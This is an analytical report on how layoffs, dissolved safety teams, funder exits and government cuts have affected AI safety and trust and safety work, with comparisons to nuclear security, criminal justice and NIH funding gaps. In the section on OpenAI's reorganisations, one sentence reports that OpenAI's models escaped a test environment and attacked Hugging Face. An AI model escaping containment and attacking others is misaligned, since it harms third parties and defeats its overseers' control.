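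Likes on hateful posts rose by 70%, which suggests that more people saw them. Likes on ordinary posts rose less, but the size of the increase is unclear, because the paper gives it as 4% in one place and 24% in another, and its weekly totals imply about 32%.

Hickey and colleagues don't attribute the increase to the layoffs or to anything else X did. Hate speech had begun to rise just before Musk took over, perhaps because users expected him to relax the rules. Twitter also let many banned users return, and the US held midterm elections in November. The study covers only English posts, about 31% of those on the platform, and misses coded language that only some readers would recognise as hateful. X also withdrew the researchers' access to data during the study, so their sample for 2023 was smaller.

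Changes in who used the platform may also explain some of it. Barrie (2022), in *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?*, analysed about 4.9 million posts by politically contentious accounts that had bought verification badges. Likes and other responses to their posts rose after the takeover, probably, Barrie thought, because users who agreed with those accounts had become more active. Moderators can do little about that, because most of the posts broke no rules.

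X says people see less hate speech than before because it now makes hateful posts less visible instead of deleting them. In *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* (2026), a review of the evidence, Jonathan Stray argues that both X and its critics could be right, because outside researchers mostly count how many hateful posts people write, while X counts how often people see them. The analytics company Sprinklr found that in January and February 2023, among posts containing slurs from the same list, toxic posts got about a third as many views as the others. X has never explained how it calculated its figures, and since it closed its free access for academics, outsiders would have to pay at least $42,000 a month to check them.

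Another peer-reviewed study, *Declining information quality under new platform governance*, found a small but statistically significant shift from high-quality to low-quality sources in what users shared, both in a panel of registered US voters and in a large sample of all posts. This shift also followed both the layoffs and the new policies.

None of these studies can separate the effect of having fewer staff from that of having a new owner with different rules. A better test would compare languages or countries where Twitter cut moderators by different amounts but applied the same rules, but the published figures aren't detailed enough. Measuring the effect of the cuts at Microsoft would be harder still, because the ethics team reviewed products before release, and nobody outside the company knows which mistakes it would have caught in the year after the layoffs.

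The cuts probably slowed Twitter's responses to abuse. Hate speech increased for at least seven months, but it is unknown how much of that increase came from losing staff.

### Few alignment researchers among the people who were cut

The people who lost their jobs in these cuts mostly moderated posts, traced misinformation campaigns or checked whether an algorithm treated groups of people differently. Very few did alignment research. Most of the alignment researchers employed by companies worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic were hiring throughout 2023, and there were no reports of large cuts to DeepMind's safety teams. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and in October it announced another, Preparedness, to test models for catastrophic risks.

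The layoffs are therefore poor evidence about the size of the alignment field. Counting the job losses of 1,200 trust and safety staff at Twitter together with those of the FTX grantees would make the shock to AI safety work look many times larger than it was.

The layoffs are better evidence of what can happen to teams that depend on an employer. A nonprofit that loses a grant can live on its reserves for a while and apply to other funders. A team inside a company has no reserves and can't ask another company to fund it. The company can eliminate the team within a day, though its members are often better protected than nonprofit staff because they may get severance pay or move to another job in the company, as most of the Microsoft team did in October 2022.

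The layoffs are weaker evidence of what an AI company would do with its alignment researchers if it ran short of money. Some alignment research improves products. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as alignment research and helped make ChatGPT useful enough to sell. A company in trouble would have good reason to keep the researchers who do such work. Research on problems that may arise only with much more capable models would be easier to postpone, and in that respect it resembles the work of Twitter's AI ethics team more than that of its moderators.

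No leading AI company has yet had to make this choice because of a lack of money, but several have closed or reorganized safety teams anyway.

### Safety teams dissolved at growing companies

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had both just resigned. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised share. The remaining members moved to other research teams.

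At the time, OpenAI was short of computing power rather than money. Five months later it raised $6.6 billion from investors who valued it at $157 billion. But it could not use the same chips for alignment research and for training or running a product at the same time. Rapid growth can worsen the shortage, since more customers need more computing power.

More reorganisations followed at OpenAI. In October 2024 it dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for more powerful AI. In February 2026 it broke up a team that explained its mission to staff and the public, and moved the six or seven members to other jobs. That July it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a research leader who became vice-president of research and safety, while Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, was leaving. According to *OpenAI folds safety into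 research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had made its safety organisation report to a research leader.

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said in an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

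The two accounts largely agree about who now does the work, but differ over whether people with separate leaders still form a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so a headcount would show no change. Constantin sees a drawback in no single team having an overview of the risks. That could matter if, say, a model's skill at hacking and its ability to improve itself were each acceptable alone but dangerous together. But specialists who work closely with the relevant researchers may spot problems sooner.

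Meta went further and replaced people with software. In October 2025 it laid off more than 100 people in its risk organisation, whose staff checked products against privacy rules and a settlement with US regulators. The company said its programme had matured and that it would automate more of the routine reviews. Its revenue in the quarter that had just ended was 26% higher than a year earlier, so the usual explanation for such cuts, that business is bad, does not apply. The work of these staff was closer to that of the teams cut in 2023 than to alignment research.

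People also left for reasons unrelated to budgets. In February 2026, researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly and warned about the risks of AI (Barrett, *AI safety shake-up*, 2026). In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". They had accused it of putting corporate interests before safety (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

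### How much of this was about money

A shortage of money explains why there were so many layoffs in 2022 and 2023, but it explains less about why a company cut one team rather than another. Managers who have to cut 10% of their staff still decide whom to cut, and they tend to keep the teams they consider most important.

Microsoft could easily have afforded to keep the last seven members of its ethics and society team. If each cost $300,000 a year, closing the team saved about $2.1 million a year. In the month it announced the layoffs, Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI, nearly 5,000 times as much. In an October 2022 recording obtained by Platformer, Montgomery told the team that senior executives were pressing to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. The company may have thought a central ethics team would slow that down, or that the product teams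 could do its work better.

Money had more to do with the cuts at Twitter, which had large debts and was losing advertisers. But Musk also wanted fewer restrictions on speech, so he would probably have reduced moderation even if Twitter had been profitable. Meta made its early 2023 cuts while trying to save money, but it broke up its Responsible AI team after its revenue had recovered.

A growing company can close a well-known safety team and still employ more people on safety overall. Press reports put OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 in 2026, which by most accounts is more than before it disbanded Superalignment, although nobody has published comparable figures for the two years. In a boom, researchers whose team closes can often move to a competitor. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of resigning and led a new alignment team there. But if a fall in AI valuations forced several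 companies to make cuts at once, researchers might have nowhere to go.

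## Money lost when funders changed course, 2024 to 2026

Companies closed safety teams while their revenue was growing, and philanthropists have also stopped funding work they could still afford. In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, told several kinds of grantees that their funding would end. Good Ventures funded most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommended and expected its total giving to keep rising.

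### Good Ventures leaves some areas

Good Ventures said the areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one field. Open Philanthropy gave more than $750 million in 2023, so 5% would have been about $38 million across all its causes, not only AI safety. Good Ventures also stopped entering new causes for the time being. It apologised to the grantees and told them the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

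Neither organisation published a list of the areas. On the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, one user named wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, gene editing, and digital minds, the study of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. In *An update from Good Ventures*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), confirmed that digital minds was a new area his staff had hoped to explore. Lightcone learned that Good Ventures would stop funding almost all projects that helped build the rationality community, the loose group around LessWrong that was among the first to worry about AI.

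Good Ventures said it had added many fields in a couple of years without accounting for how much of its leaders' time each one took. In the comments under Berger's post, Moskovitz wrote that energy, attention, stress and political influence were "more finite than capital". He had thought about insect welfare for a long time, for example, but still wasn't convinced it deserved money ahead of chickens or pigs, and he preferred to let someone who felt strongly about it take over. He also worried that research on digital minds would lead people to think AI is dangerous only if it becomes conscious.

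Moskovitz had once suggested endowing a regrantor so that Good Ventures would no longer be responsible for its choices, but his team told him that critics would blame him anyway. Good Ventures had already had this experience in San Francisco, where many people associated it with Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney Moskovitz had not voted for, because of a 2019 grant to a group that later supported Boudin.

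### The argument between Moskovitz and Habryka

Oliver Habryka of Lightcone objected that Good Ventures' exclusions were a blacklist rather than a shorter list of priorities. Good Ventures still funded AI safety, which Lightcone worked on, but Open Philanthropy could no longer recommend a grant to Lightcone. Moskovitz replied that he had first tried to make narrower exclusions but could not predict well enough which grants he would later regret. He settled for broad exclusions, knowing he would turn down some good projects.

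Habryka also thought the exclusions would drive other donors away. He thought unusual ideas had attracted people like Jaan Tallinn, Jed McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin, who made fortunes in technology or cryptocurrency and gave to AI safety. Moskovitz doubted that these donors had needed Open Philanthropy's example, and he had seen effective altruism become less appealing to other funders as it took on more fringe causes. Both relied on impressions of a few rich people, so it is hard to say who was right.

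Many readers concluded that Moskovitz was mainly protecting his reputation, though he complained that they kept ignoring his other reasons. One commenter pointed out that most of the bad press about effective altruism in the previous year concerned areas that Good Ventures continued to fund, which suggests that reputation was not the whole explanation. Another noticed a conflict between two things Moskovitz wanted. With more funders in the field, no single one would have to answer for everything, but none could stop the others from backing projects that embarrassed them all, as had happened with FTX.

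Everyone in the discussion seemed to agree that relying so heavily on one funder was unwise. Berger called it a "structural risk". Habryka blamed Open Philanthropy, which he said had discouraged him from working on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightspeed Grants, two attempts to make it easier for other donors to give. A commenter replied that Tallinn was already funding both, so Open Philanthropy's money would only have made them less independent. But Habryka had asked for money to build and run the system, not to give away, and he hoped a better system would attract new donors. Moskovitz accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. When FTX appeared, he had thought more funders were coming.

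### Who lost money and who replaced it

Open Philanthropy had begun to withdraw from Lightcone before the announcement. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records two grants worth $2.96 million over two years. Most of the money was for LessWrong and some exploratory projects, and $370,000 was an exit grant for Lightcone's other work, a final payment to soften the end of funding.

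Lightcone's spending fell from $8 million a year to $3 million, but most of the fall came in 2023, so the 2024 decision can't have caused it alone. The FTX collapse had removed another large funder. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka said Moskovitz's attitude changed between mid-2023 and early 2024. The hosts describe the episode as pretty one-sided.

Buterin and McCaleb each gave Lightcone Infrastructure $1 million in 2023. But in November 2024, Lightcone had only about $200,000 in the bank and expected to spend about $3 million over the next year. Without new income, its cash would have lasted less than a month.

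Other AI safety groups that Good Ventures would not fund also had a harder time raising money. One of SFF's 2024 grant recommenders estimated that such groups had access to only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money and had to offer 1.5 to 3 times as much value per dollar to get funded. SFF had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in that round. It gave more than $19 million, partly because it saw so many good projects that Good Ventures would not support, but many of them still received less than they needed.

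The animal welfare groups are outside AI safety, but their case is an example of a funder leaving in an orderly way. Wild Animal Initiative, which funds and carries out research on the lives of wild animals, got about half its budget from Open Philanthropy. It learned in the summer of 2024 that this funding would end, but its grant of $2 million a year ran until June 2026. Within months the Navigation Fund, McCaleb's foundation, made a non-binding promise to support Open Philanthropy's former animal grantees through 2026, according to the group's *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* (2024). For Wild Animal Initiative, that meant about $1 million for the second half of 2026.

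The Navigation Fund also supported work on insects at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In the discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (2024), someone writing about Rethink Priorities' finances guessed that it had also lost significant money for research on digital minds. Other donors had replaced some of that money, but none had committed for the long term.

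### Right-of-centre policy work and a partial reversal

In the same discussion, people argued about whether Open Philanthropy would still fund AI policy groups on the American right. Habryka believed it would fund nobody even close to right of centre. Another commenter replied "This is false" but gave no evidence. Others found counterexamples, including funding for a conservative-leaning think tank in Norway, three grants to the centrist Niskanen Center for immigration work, and a 2021 grant to the American Conservative Union for criminal justice reform.

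None of these examples settles the question, because the Norwegian grant concerned foreign aid, the American ones did not concern AI, and at least one came years before the change. Habryka had an AI model search Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants for any to right-leaning American political groups, and concluded that there were no public examples. The method was crude, and some grants may not have been public.

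According to a 1 October 2025 update under Berger's post, Good Ventures would consider "a wider range of recommendations in right-of-center AI policy". This implies that it had previously considered a narrower range, but not that it had refused all such recommendations. Good Ventures also became open to research on digital minds and, case by case, to some work on the long-term future. Open Philanthropy did not consider this a huge change, because by then it was also advising other donors who could pay for such work.

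The reversal came about 16 months after the announcement. A researcher who left the study of digital minds in the summer of 2024 would probably have had another job by then. An organisation with 18 months of reserves could have waited, but few small organisations have that much.

### The Long-Term Future Fund closes

In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund had more good applications than it could pay for. By the summer of 2026 it had about $3.7 million and was making hardly any grants. These are the figures that Manifund gives, based for 2025 and 2026 on the fund's public database:

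| | Typical year through 2024 | 2025 | 2026, first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 100–200 | 20 | 13 |
| Amount | $5m–6m | $1.2m | $0.69m |

The later figures are probably too low. The 2026 total more than doubled in two weeks that autumn as the fund added old grants, and a separate chart on its website shows $1.52 million for the year. Even that is only about 50% to 60% of what the fund used to give in six months.

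In August 2026 the managers closed the fund. Caleb Parikh, who led it, gave his reasons in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) and noted that the other managers might not share all of them. When the fund began in 2017, few others made grants for AI safety, but several organisations now make many small ones. The managers had always worked on the fund part-time, because it was meant to rely on people who spent most of their time doing AI safety work, and they now had other projects that seemed more valuable.

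The fund also belonged to a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and many of the grants Parikh liked best were awkward for a charity to make because they went to individuals, companies, or work close to politics. He found himself considering only grants that would not cause the centre too much trouble. He thought this policy was reasonable for the centre, but he did not want to work that way himself.

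Parikh also disagreed with the common view that AI safety needs more people to evaluate grants. He thought it mattered more to notice important ideas that everyone else had missed, and that reading applications all day was not a good way to develop that skill. But a fund can hardly run an open application process without someone reading the applications, and the fall in grants suggests that part-time managers had too little time to read them.

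The Centre for Effective Altruism replaced the fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. The name changed because the old fund's managers thought that donors had trusted them personally and that a new team should earn its own reputation. The old fund gave about $0.9 million to the new one and set aside the other $2.8 million for its existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons. By 1 November, the new fund had not published any grants, but it had promised its first report by the end of the year.

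The closure also affected people who give through other funds. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that since 2023 the fund had relied on two organisations to choose its grants in this area. One did so through the Long-Term Future Fund, and the other, Longview Philanthropy, through its Emerging Challenges Fund, which is also closing. Donors who thought they were spreading their money across two funds lost both in the same year.

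### Where small grantees can go now

Someone who wants a few months' pay to try a research idea has more choices in late 2026 than in 2023:

| Programme | Grant size | Usual or target wait |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | 5 days |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | Usually $20,000–$200,000 | 12 days |
| Manifund's Falcon Fund | Mostly $25,000–$150,000 | About a week |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not published | 21 days for a first answer |
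| Transformative AI Fund | Usually under $150,000 | 6–8 weeks, currently longer |

BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by 1 November 2026, almost all of them that year. The total is more than the Long-Term Future Fund gave in a typical year, though the average grant is only about $7,200 and some of the money is for biosecurity. The GTR fund, the most independent of these newcomers, gets its money from Jan Beckers, a German technology investor who in September 2026 committed €50 million over three to seven years.

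Applicants had fewer options in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund, the best-known fund for small grants, had nearly stopped making them, and BlueDot had made only 27 grants, worth about $12,000 in total, before 2026. Applicants could still turn to Coefficient Giving, which ran its own grants for people changing careers, or to Manifund. But nobody announced the Long-Term Future Fund's slowdown in early 2025, so some people probably spent weeks on applications that had little chance.

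The new programmes also depend partly on the same donor. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and in September 2026 it transferred its career-change programme to BlueDot, with a grant to support it. BlueDot has raised $71 million in total, so it has other backers. But if Good Ventures changed course again, an applicant rejected by one fund might find that the next had lost money too.

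Many people are looking for small grants, as applications to one new fund show. In 2026, grantmaking.ai received 581 applications and funded 33, or about 6%, with $1 million from a single donor, Anton Makiievskyi. Its reviewers had endorsed 91 projects, so almost two-thirds of those went unfunded. The fund has not announced another round.

### Promises that shrank or ran out

The Navigation Fund, which rescued the animal welfare groups, had announced that it would also give $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund found no sign that this had happened, and the figure is no longer on the fund's website. The fund may have made some AI grants without announcing them, but AI safety groups could not have planned around those.

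The $20 million would have been a large sum in 2024, when the field was smaller. Adding it to that year's grants would have raised the total from $111 million to $131 million and the effective number of funders from 2.8 to 3.5. Anyone who counted the announced money as already paid would have thought the field more financially secure than it was.

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, distributed most of its $10 million fund in 2024 and 2025. The Meridian Institute, which had been running the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum last named grantees in December 2025 and plans to spend the remaining money on a few narrow research projects.

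This fund was a one-off, so its end was to be expected. But when the money runs out, a university group that used it to hire a researcher faces the same problem as one whose funder has changed its mind. Like this fund, OpenAI's grants of about $10 million in 2024 did not commit the backer to another year. Company grants made up about $13 million of the field's funding in 2024.

Two smaller changes came with little or no warning. The Future of Life Institute paused its PhD fellowships while it reconsiders the programme, and is not taking applications in autumn 2026. On 30 September 2026, SFF published a recommendation to fund the alignment researcher John Wentworth, then withdrew it three days later because of public statements he had made. He had already received a faster grant, but the funders would not pay the rest. SFF warns on its website that details of its other recommendations may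 change.

The organisers of SFF's main 2026 round admitted that the process had caused confusion and delays, and that some projects recommended by their own evaluators went unfunded. These projects missed out even though the round gave about twice the maximum SFF had expected.

### Government budgets

The US government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. Its director left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. Around the same time, NIST dismissed some staff who were still on probation, whom US agencies can dismiss more easily than others. A new institute has many such staff because it has hired almost everyone recently. It is unclear how many of those dismissed worked at the institute.

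In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its purpose. CAISI still tests AI models, but it works mainly on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on helping American companies. Staff who had joined to study how AI might escape human control had more reason to leave than those who tested whether models could help hackers.

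The National Science Foundation (NSF) began terminating grants in April 2025 and ended more than 1,000 within a few months. Courts later ordered it to restore some, including grants at the University of California. Many of the terminated grants concerned diversity or misinformation, so the direct loss to AI safety was probably small. The NSF had provided about 9% of the field's grants in 2024 through a $20 million programme, but it had planned the programme only for 2023 and 2024, so researchers would have needed new funding even without the terminations.

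Some federal money has since returned through AI Forge, a programme that the NSF runs with DARPA, the US military's research agency, in cooperation with CAISI. It pays universities to study how to understand, control and test AI systems. Applications for its second cycle were due in November 2026, with awards of about $1.5 million each. Seven such awards would total slightly more than the NSF spent on AI safety in 2024.

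But each award lasts only one year, so the programme adds money without making jobs much more secure. A PhD student needs about five years of funding, so a professor who takes one on with this money is relying on AI Forge or another funder to cover the other four.

The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has had a budget of about £66 million a year, more than eight times what Congress allowed the American institute for 2024. Its Alignment Project relies partly on companies and philanthropists, so a fall in AI share prices could affect even a government programme.

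In October 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. This will help researchers who already have jobs, but they can't use it to pay salaries.

### How much notice people had

| Who lost money or work | What happened | Time to adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Wild Animal Initiative | Existing grant ran to June 2026 | About two years |
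| New York University's wild animal programme | Exit grant kept it going until August 2025 | About a year |
| Lightcone, work other than LessWrong | Exit grant of $370,000 in 2023 | Probably a few months at most |
| John Wentworth | SFF withdrew its recommendation | Three days after the announcement |
| NSF grantees | Grants terminated | Usually none |
| NIST probationary staff | Dismissed | Little or none |

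Good Ventures gave the animal welfare groups far more time to find new funding than FTX's grantees had. Good Ventures' *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program (2024)* records an exit grant of $200,000, about a year's support, and the Navigation Fund then promised enough for another year and a half. Both groups had found a new funder long before the Good Ventures money ran out.

Lightcone's exit grant was less useful. It was $370,000, which would have covered less than three weeks of the whole organisation's spending of $8 million a year, though it was meant for only part of the work. Habryka recalled waiting six months for an answer to that funding request and then, while he still expected to discuss his plans, learning that Open Philanthropy would support only LessWrong.

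Even two years' notice did not protect everyone. Wild Animal Initiative cut its 2025 budget for grants to academics from $2 million to $670,000, according to *Wild Animal Initiative 2024 review and 2025 plans* (2024). Its own grant still had about 18 months to run. Cutting early was sensible because it let the group keep its staff and save money for later, but it also shows how a regrantor can pass a shock on to the people it funds before losing any money itself.

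One commenter under Berger's post compared a funder's exit to a mass layoff. American law requires large employers to give more warning when they dismiss many people at once, since they will all be looking for work at the same time. When a funder leaves a whole area, its grantees likewise all ask the same few donors for money at once, so they need more time than a single group that has lost a grant.

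How much time they need depends on the other funders' calendars. Applications for SFF's main 2026 round closed on 22 April, and SFF published its recommendations on 30 September. If it keeps the same dates in 2027, a group that lost its main grant in May 2026 would wait about 16 months for an answer from the next round. It could apply for one of SFF's faster Speculation Grants in the meantime, but the roughly 40 people who approve those can each grant only $400,000 to $500,000 in total.

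## What happened in other fields that lost a main funder

The FTX collapse is four years old, and nobody seems to have tracked what its grantees did next. Other fields have longer or better records. The MacArthur Foundation gave groups working on nuclear weapons about three years' notice that it was leaving the field. The JEHT Foundation, which funded criminal justice reform, closed within weeks when its donors lost their money in a fraud. Tax records show what happened to people in American biomedical science when the government grants they depended on arrived late.

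### Nuclear security after MacArthur

MacArthur had funded work on nuclear weapons since the 1980s. In 2015 it set out to end the production of weapons-usable material and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025. Five years later it concluded that there was "no longer a line of sight" to that goal, according to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. It accepted that its grantees had achieved a good deal, but told them in February 2021 that the programme would end.

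Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, thought this was the wrong test. He told Inside Philanthropy (*MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*) that governments had been working on the problem since the 1960s and that nobody should have expected to solve it in five or ten years. A funder that sets a very ambitious goal with a deadline may leave a field even though its work was useful.

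Estimates of MacArthur's share of philanthropic money for nuclear security range from about a third to a half. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) put it at $15 million of $47 million a year, or 32%, using data from the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of foundations. MacArthur itself estimated about 45%. Cirincione wrote in *Acknowledging Failure* that MacArthur's exit cut foundation funding in half.

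| Philanthropic money for nuclear issues | Per year |
|---|---|
| All funders, before the exit | $47m |
| MacArthur's part, 2014–2020 average | $15m |
| All funders after 2023, as Toma forecast | $42m |
| All funders in 2023, as Cirincione reported | $23m |

Toma expected a small gap because Longview Philanthropy, a newer funder, planned to give about $10 million a year. The 2023 total was $19 million below that forecast and $24 million below the earlier total. The loss of MacArthur's usual giving would explain only $15 million of the $24 million drop. Either other funders also gave less, or the two totals count different things. MacArthur made its last grant decisions before 2023, so a count by year of award would include none of its money for 2023, even though grantees were still receiving it.

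The MacArthur Foundation's final nuclear grants came to roughly $30 million over three years, or two-thirds of its previous yearly rate. About $12.8 million of this was unrestricted funding for ten organisations that the field depended on. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) found that all ten had tried to raise replacement funding and nearly half had found some, though even a small amount counted. Most of the ten doubted that they could carry on as before. The interviews ended in July 2024, about seven months after the last payments, so they would have missed most later cuts.

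Global Zero, one of the largest groups in the field, collapsed a year after Women's Action for New Directions shut down. Cirincione blames a lack of money, a lack of public support, and the groups' failure to change nuclear policy. By his dating, Women's Action for New Directions closed the year before MacArthur left, which makes it harder to blame MacArthur's exit alone.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lost $335,000 a year in funding. Tierney, its executive director, wrote to supporters "with considerable urgency" about the loss, but later told Inside Philanthropy that the centre was "very stable". The letter was partly a fundraising appeal, so the interview is probably the better guide to how much trouble the centre was in.

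Toma had predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Nobody seems to have counted the jobs lost, so it is hard to say whether this happened. A few grantees told MacArthur's evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. MacArthur had spent $5.5 million of its final grants on bringing new people and groups into the field, shortly before withdrawing much of the money that could employ them. AI safety could have the same problem on a larger scale, because a fall in funding would hit its many recent fellowship graduates before they had a track record.

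Other funders were slow to step in. In April 2025, about 16 months after MacArthur's last payments, Carnegie Corporation of New York announced a group of donors that would give up to $10.2 million over two years. Carnegie was by then the largest private funder in the field. The group's total is at most about $5.1 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used to give. Not all of the money was new. According to Carnegie's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025), Carnegie itself was providing up to $4 million, and Longview was also a member. In January 2026, two years after MacArthur's money ended, Carnegie announced eight grants from the group's call for proposals.

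The nuclear groups had more notice than almost anyone in AI safety has had, but they had few other funders to approach. AI safety has relied even more heavily on one funder, Open Philanthropy, which made 57% of the field's grants in 2024. If Open Philanthropy had left that year, the other funders would have had to more than double their giving to fill the gap, even with three years' notice.

AI safety has attracted new money much more easily than nuclear security. Its funding recovered within one to two years of the FTX collapse, while nuclear security organizations were still looking for replacement funding five years after MacArthur announced its exit. Carnegie Corporation of New York noted in its 2025 annual report that fewer foundations were supporting international security. The difference probably has more to do with donors' interest in the two subjects than with how the funders left.

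### JEHT and the Madoff fraud

The JEHT Foundation closed much more abruptly. It had supported reform of American courts and prisons since 2000 and gave away about $24 million in the year before it closed, according to LawFuel. Its money came from Jeanne and Kenneth Levy-Church, a couple whose fortune Bernard Madoff managed. On 11 December 2008 the authorities arrested Madoff for running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Four days later JEHT stopped all grantmaking and said it would close at the end of January.

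JEHT's president, Robert Crane, told grantees by email that the foundation could not pay grants it had promised or the remaining instalments of multi-year grants. It also dropped every proposal it was considering. *Many Justice Related Foundations Closing Due to the Madoff Ponzi Scheme* (2009) reproduces part of the email. The FTX Future Fund's staff had to send their grantees a similar message 14 years later.

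A grantee's position depended heavily on when its payments were due. Brown University had already received all of a grant for a guide to help lawyers and judges deal with drug addicts, and a spokesman told The Brown Daily Herald that the work would be completed (*Ponzi scheme wipes out foundation that gave to U*, 2009). The Equal Justice Initiative, an Alabama law firm that represents death row prisoners for free, got nearly a quarter of its budget from JEHT. It was expecting a payment in late December for work it had already done in 2008, but its *EJI Loses Biggest Funder Due to Madoff Scheme* announced that the money would not arrive. In all, JEHT had been due to pay it about $1.5 million, according to *Madoff Scheme Cuts Funds for Inmate Program* (2009).

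LawFuel reported that dozens of public interest legal organisations had lost money through the Madoff fraud, and that some would have to cut their budgets by up to a third. JEHT had also promised money to state projects, including DNA testing for prisoners in Texas and housing for former prisoners in Kansas.

The Ford Foundation and Atlantic Philanthropies contacted some of JEHT's grantees within weeks, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Three Foundations Close After Losing Money in Alleged Ponzi Scheme*, and several foundations later made emergency grants. Nobody seems to have published a total for these grants, but they probably fell well short of replacing JEHT's $24 million a year. Many grantees were preparing for permanently smaller budgets, and Crane said in The Chronicle's *Feeling the Loss* that few other funders worked on criminal justice or voting rights.

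Programmes that belonged to another funder were in the best position. JEHT had helped the Juvenile Detention AlternativesInitiative, which tries to keep children out of detention, expand to more parts of the country. But the Annie E. Casey Foundation ran the initiative and kept it going. Youth Today also listed JEHT grantees that worked on Models for Change, MacArthur's own juvenile justice programme, and received funding from MacArthur.

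The Equal Justice Initiative survived too. According to the 2009 article on its losses, it was likely to cut back its challenges to life sentences for young teenagers. But it kept up enough of that work that in 2012 its director, Bryan Stevenson, won *Miller v. Alabama*, in which the US Supreme Court struck down mandatory life sentences without parole for people who were under 18 at the time of their crime. However, small organisations that closed in 2009 are harder to trace than famous ones, so the known cases probably make the recovery look better than it was.

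JEHT is the closest match to FTX because in both cases a fraud cut off promised grants within days, while other donors were also losing money. It also comes closer to showing the effect of lost money alone, because JEHT's donors were among Madoff's victims and few people would have thought worse of prison reform because of him. FTX's founder, by contrast, was one of the best-known supporters of effective altruism. Losing JEHT as a main funder still left many groups planning for smaller budgets, even though there was no scandal about the cause itself.

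JEHT's grantees were probably easier to rescue than the Future Fund's in two respects. JEHT had been making grants for eight years, and many of its grantees were established organisations that Ford or MacArthur already knew. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, and many of its AI grants went to people other funders had never heard of. Crane also stayed on for some weeks and could tell other foundations what grantees needed, while the Future Fund's staff resigned the same week that FTX failed.

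### Late grants and scientists' careers

Neither case provides much evidence about what happened to individual people. The best evidence comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. Its standard research grant, the R01, supports a laboratory for several years, and the laboratory can then apply to renew it. Sometimes the renewal comes late and the laboratory has a gap between grants.

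*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied how funding gaps of more than 30 days affected about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories that each had only one R01. It linked universities' spending records, which show whom a grant paid, to tax and earnings records, which show where those people worked later.

They then used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change over time. Suppose the share of people without a job rises from 2% to 10% in the interrupted laboratories, and from 2% to 7% in laboratories whose funding continued. The increases are eight and five percentage points, so the estimated effect of the interruption is three points. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That might not hold if, for example, laboratories with weaker prospects were more likely both to have their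 funding renewed late and to lose staff anyway.

A funding interruption raised the chance that someone in a laboratory was not working in the United States by three percentage points, or 40%, which implies a rise from about 7.5% to 10.5%. The laboratories averaged seven people each, so roughly one extra person stopped working in the country for every five interrupted laboratories. This happened even though the funding was delayed rather than cancelled, and the gap could be as short as about a month.

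The effects differed by type of worker:

| Group | Effect of an interruption |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the sample | Three points more likely not to be working in the US |
| People it pushed out of US employment | About half appear to have left the country for good; 90% less likely to publish in a given year |
| Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers | Larger effects than for the group as a whole |
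| People still working in the US | Earned 20% less than those without an interruption, with the largest falls among trainees and other non-faculty staff |

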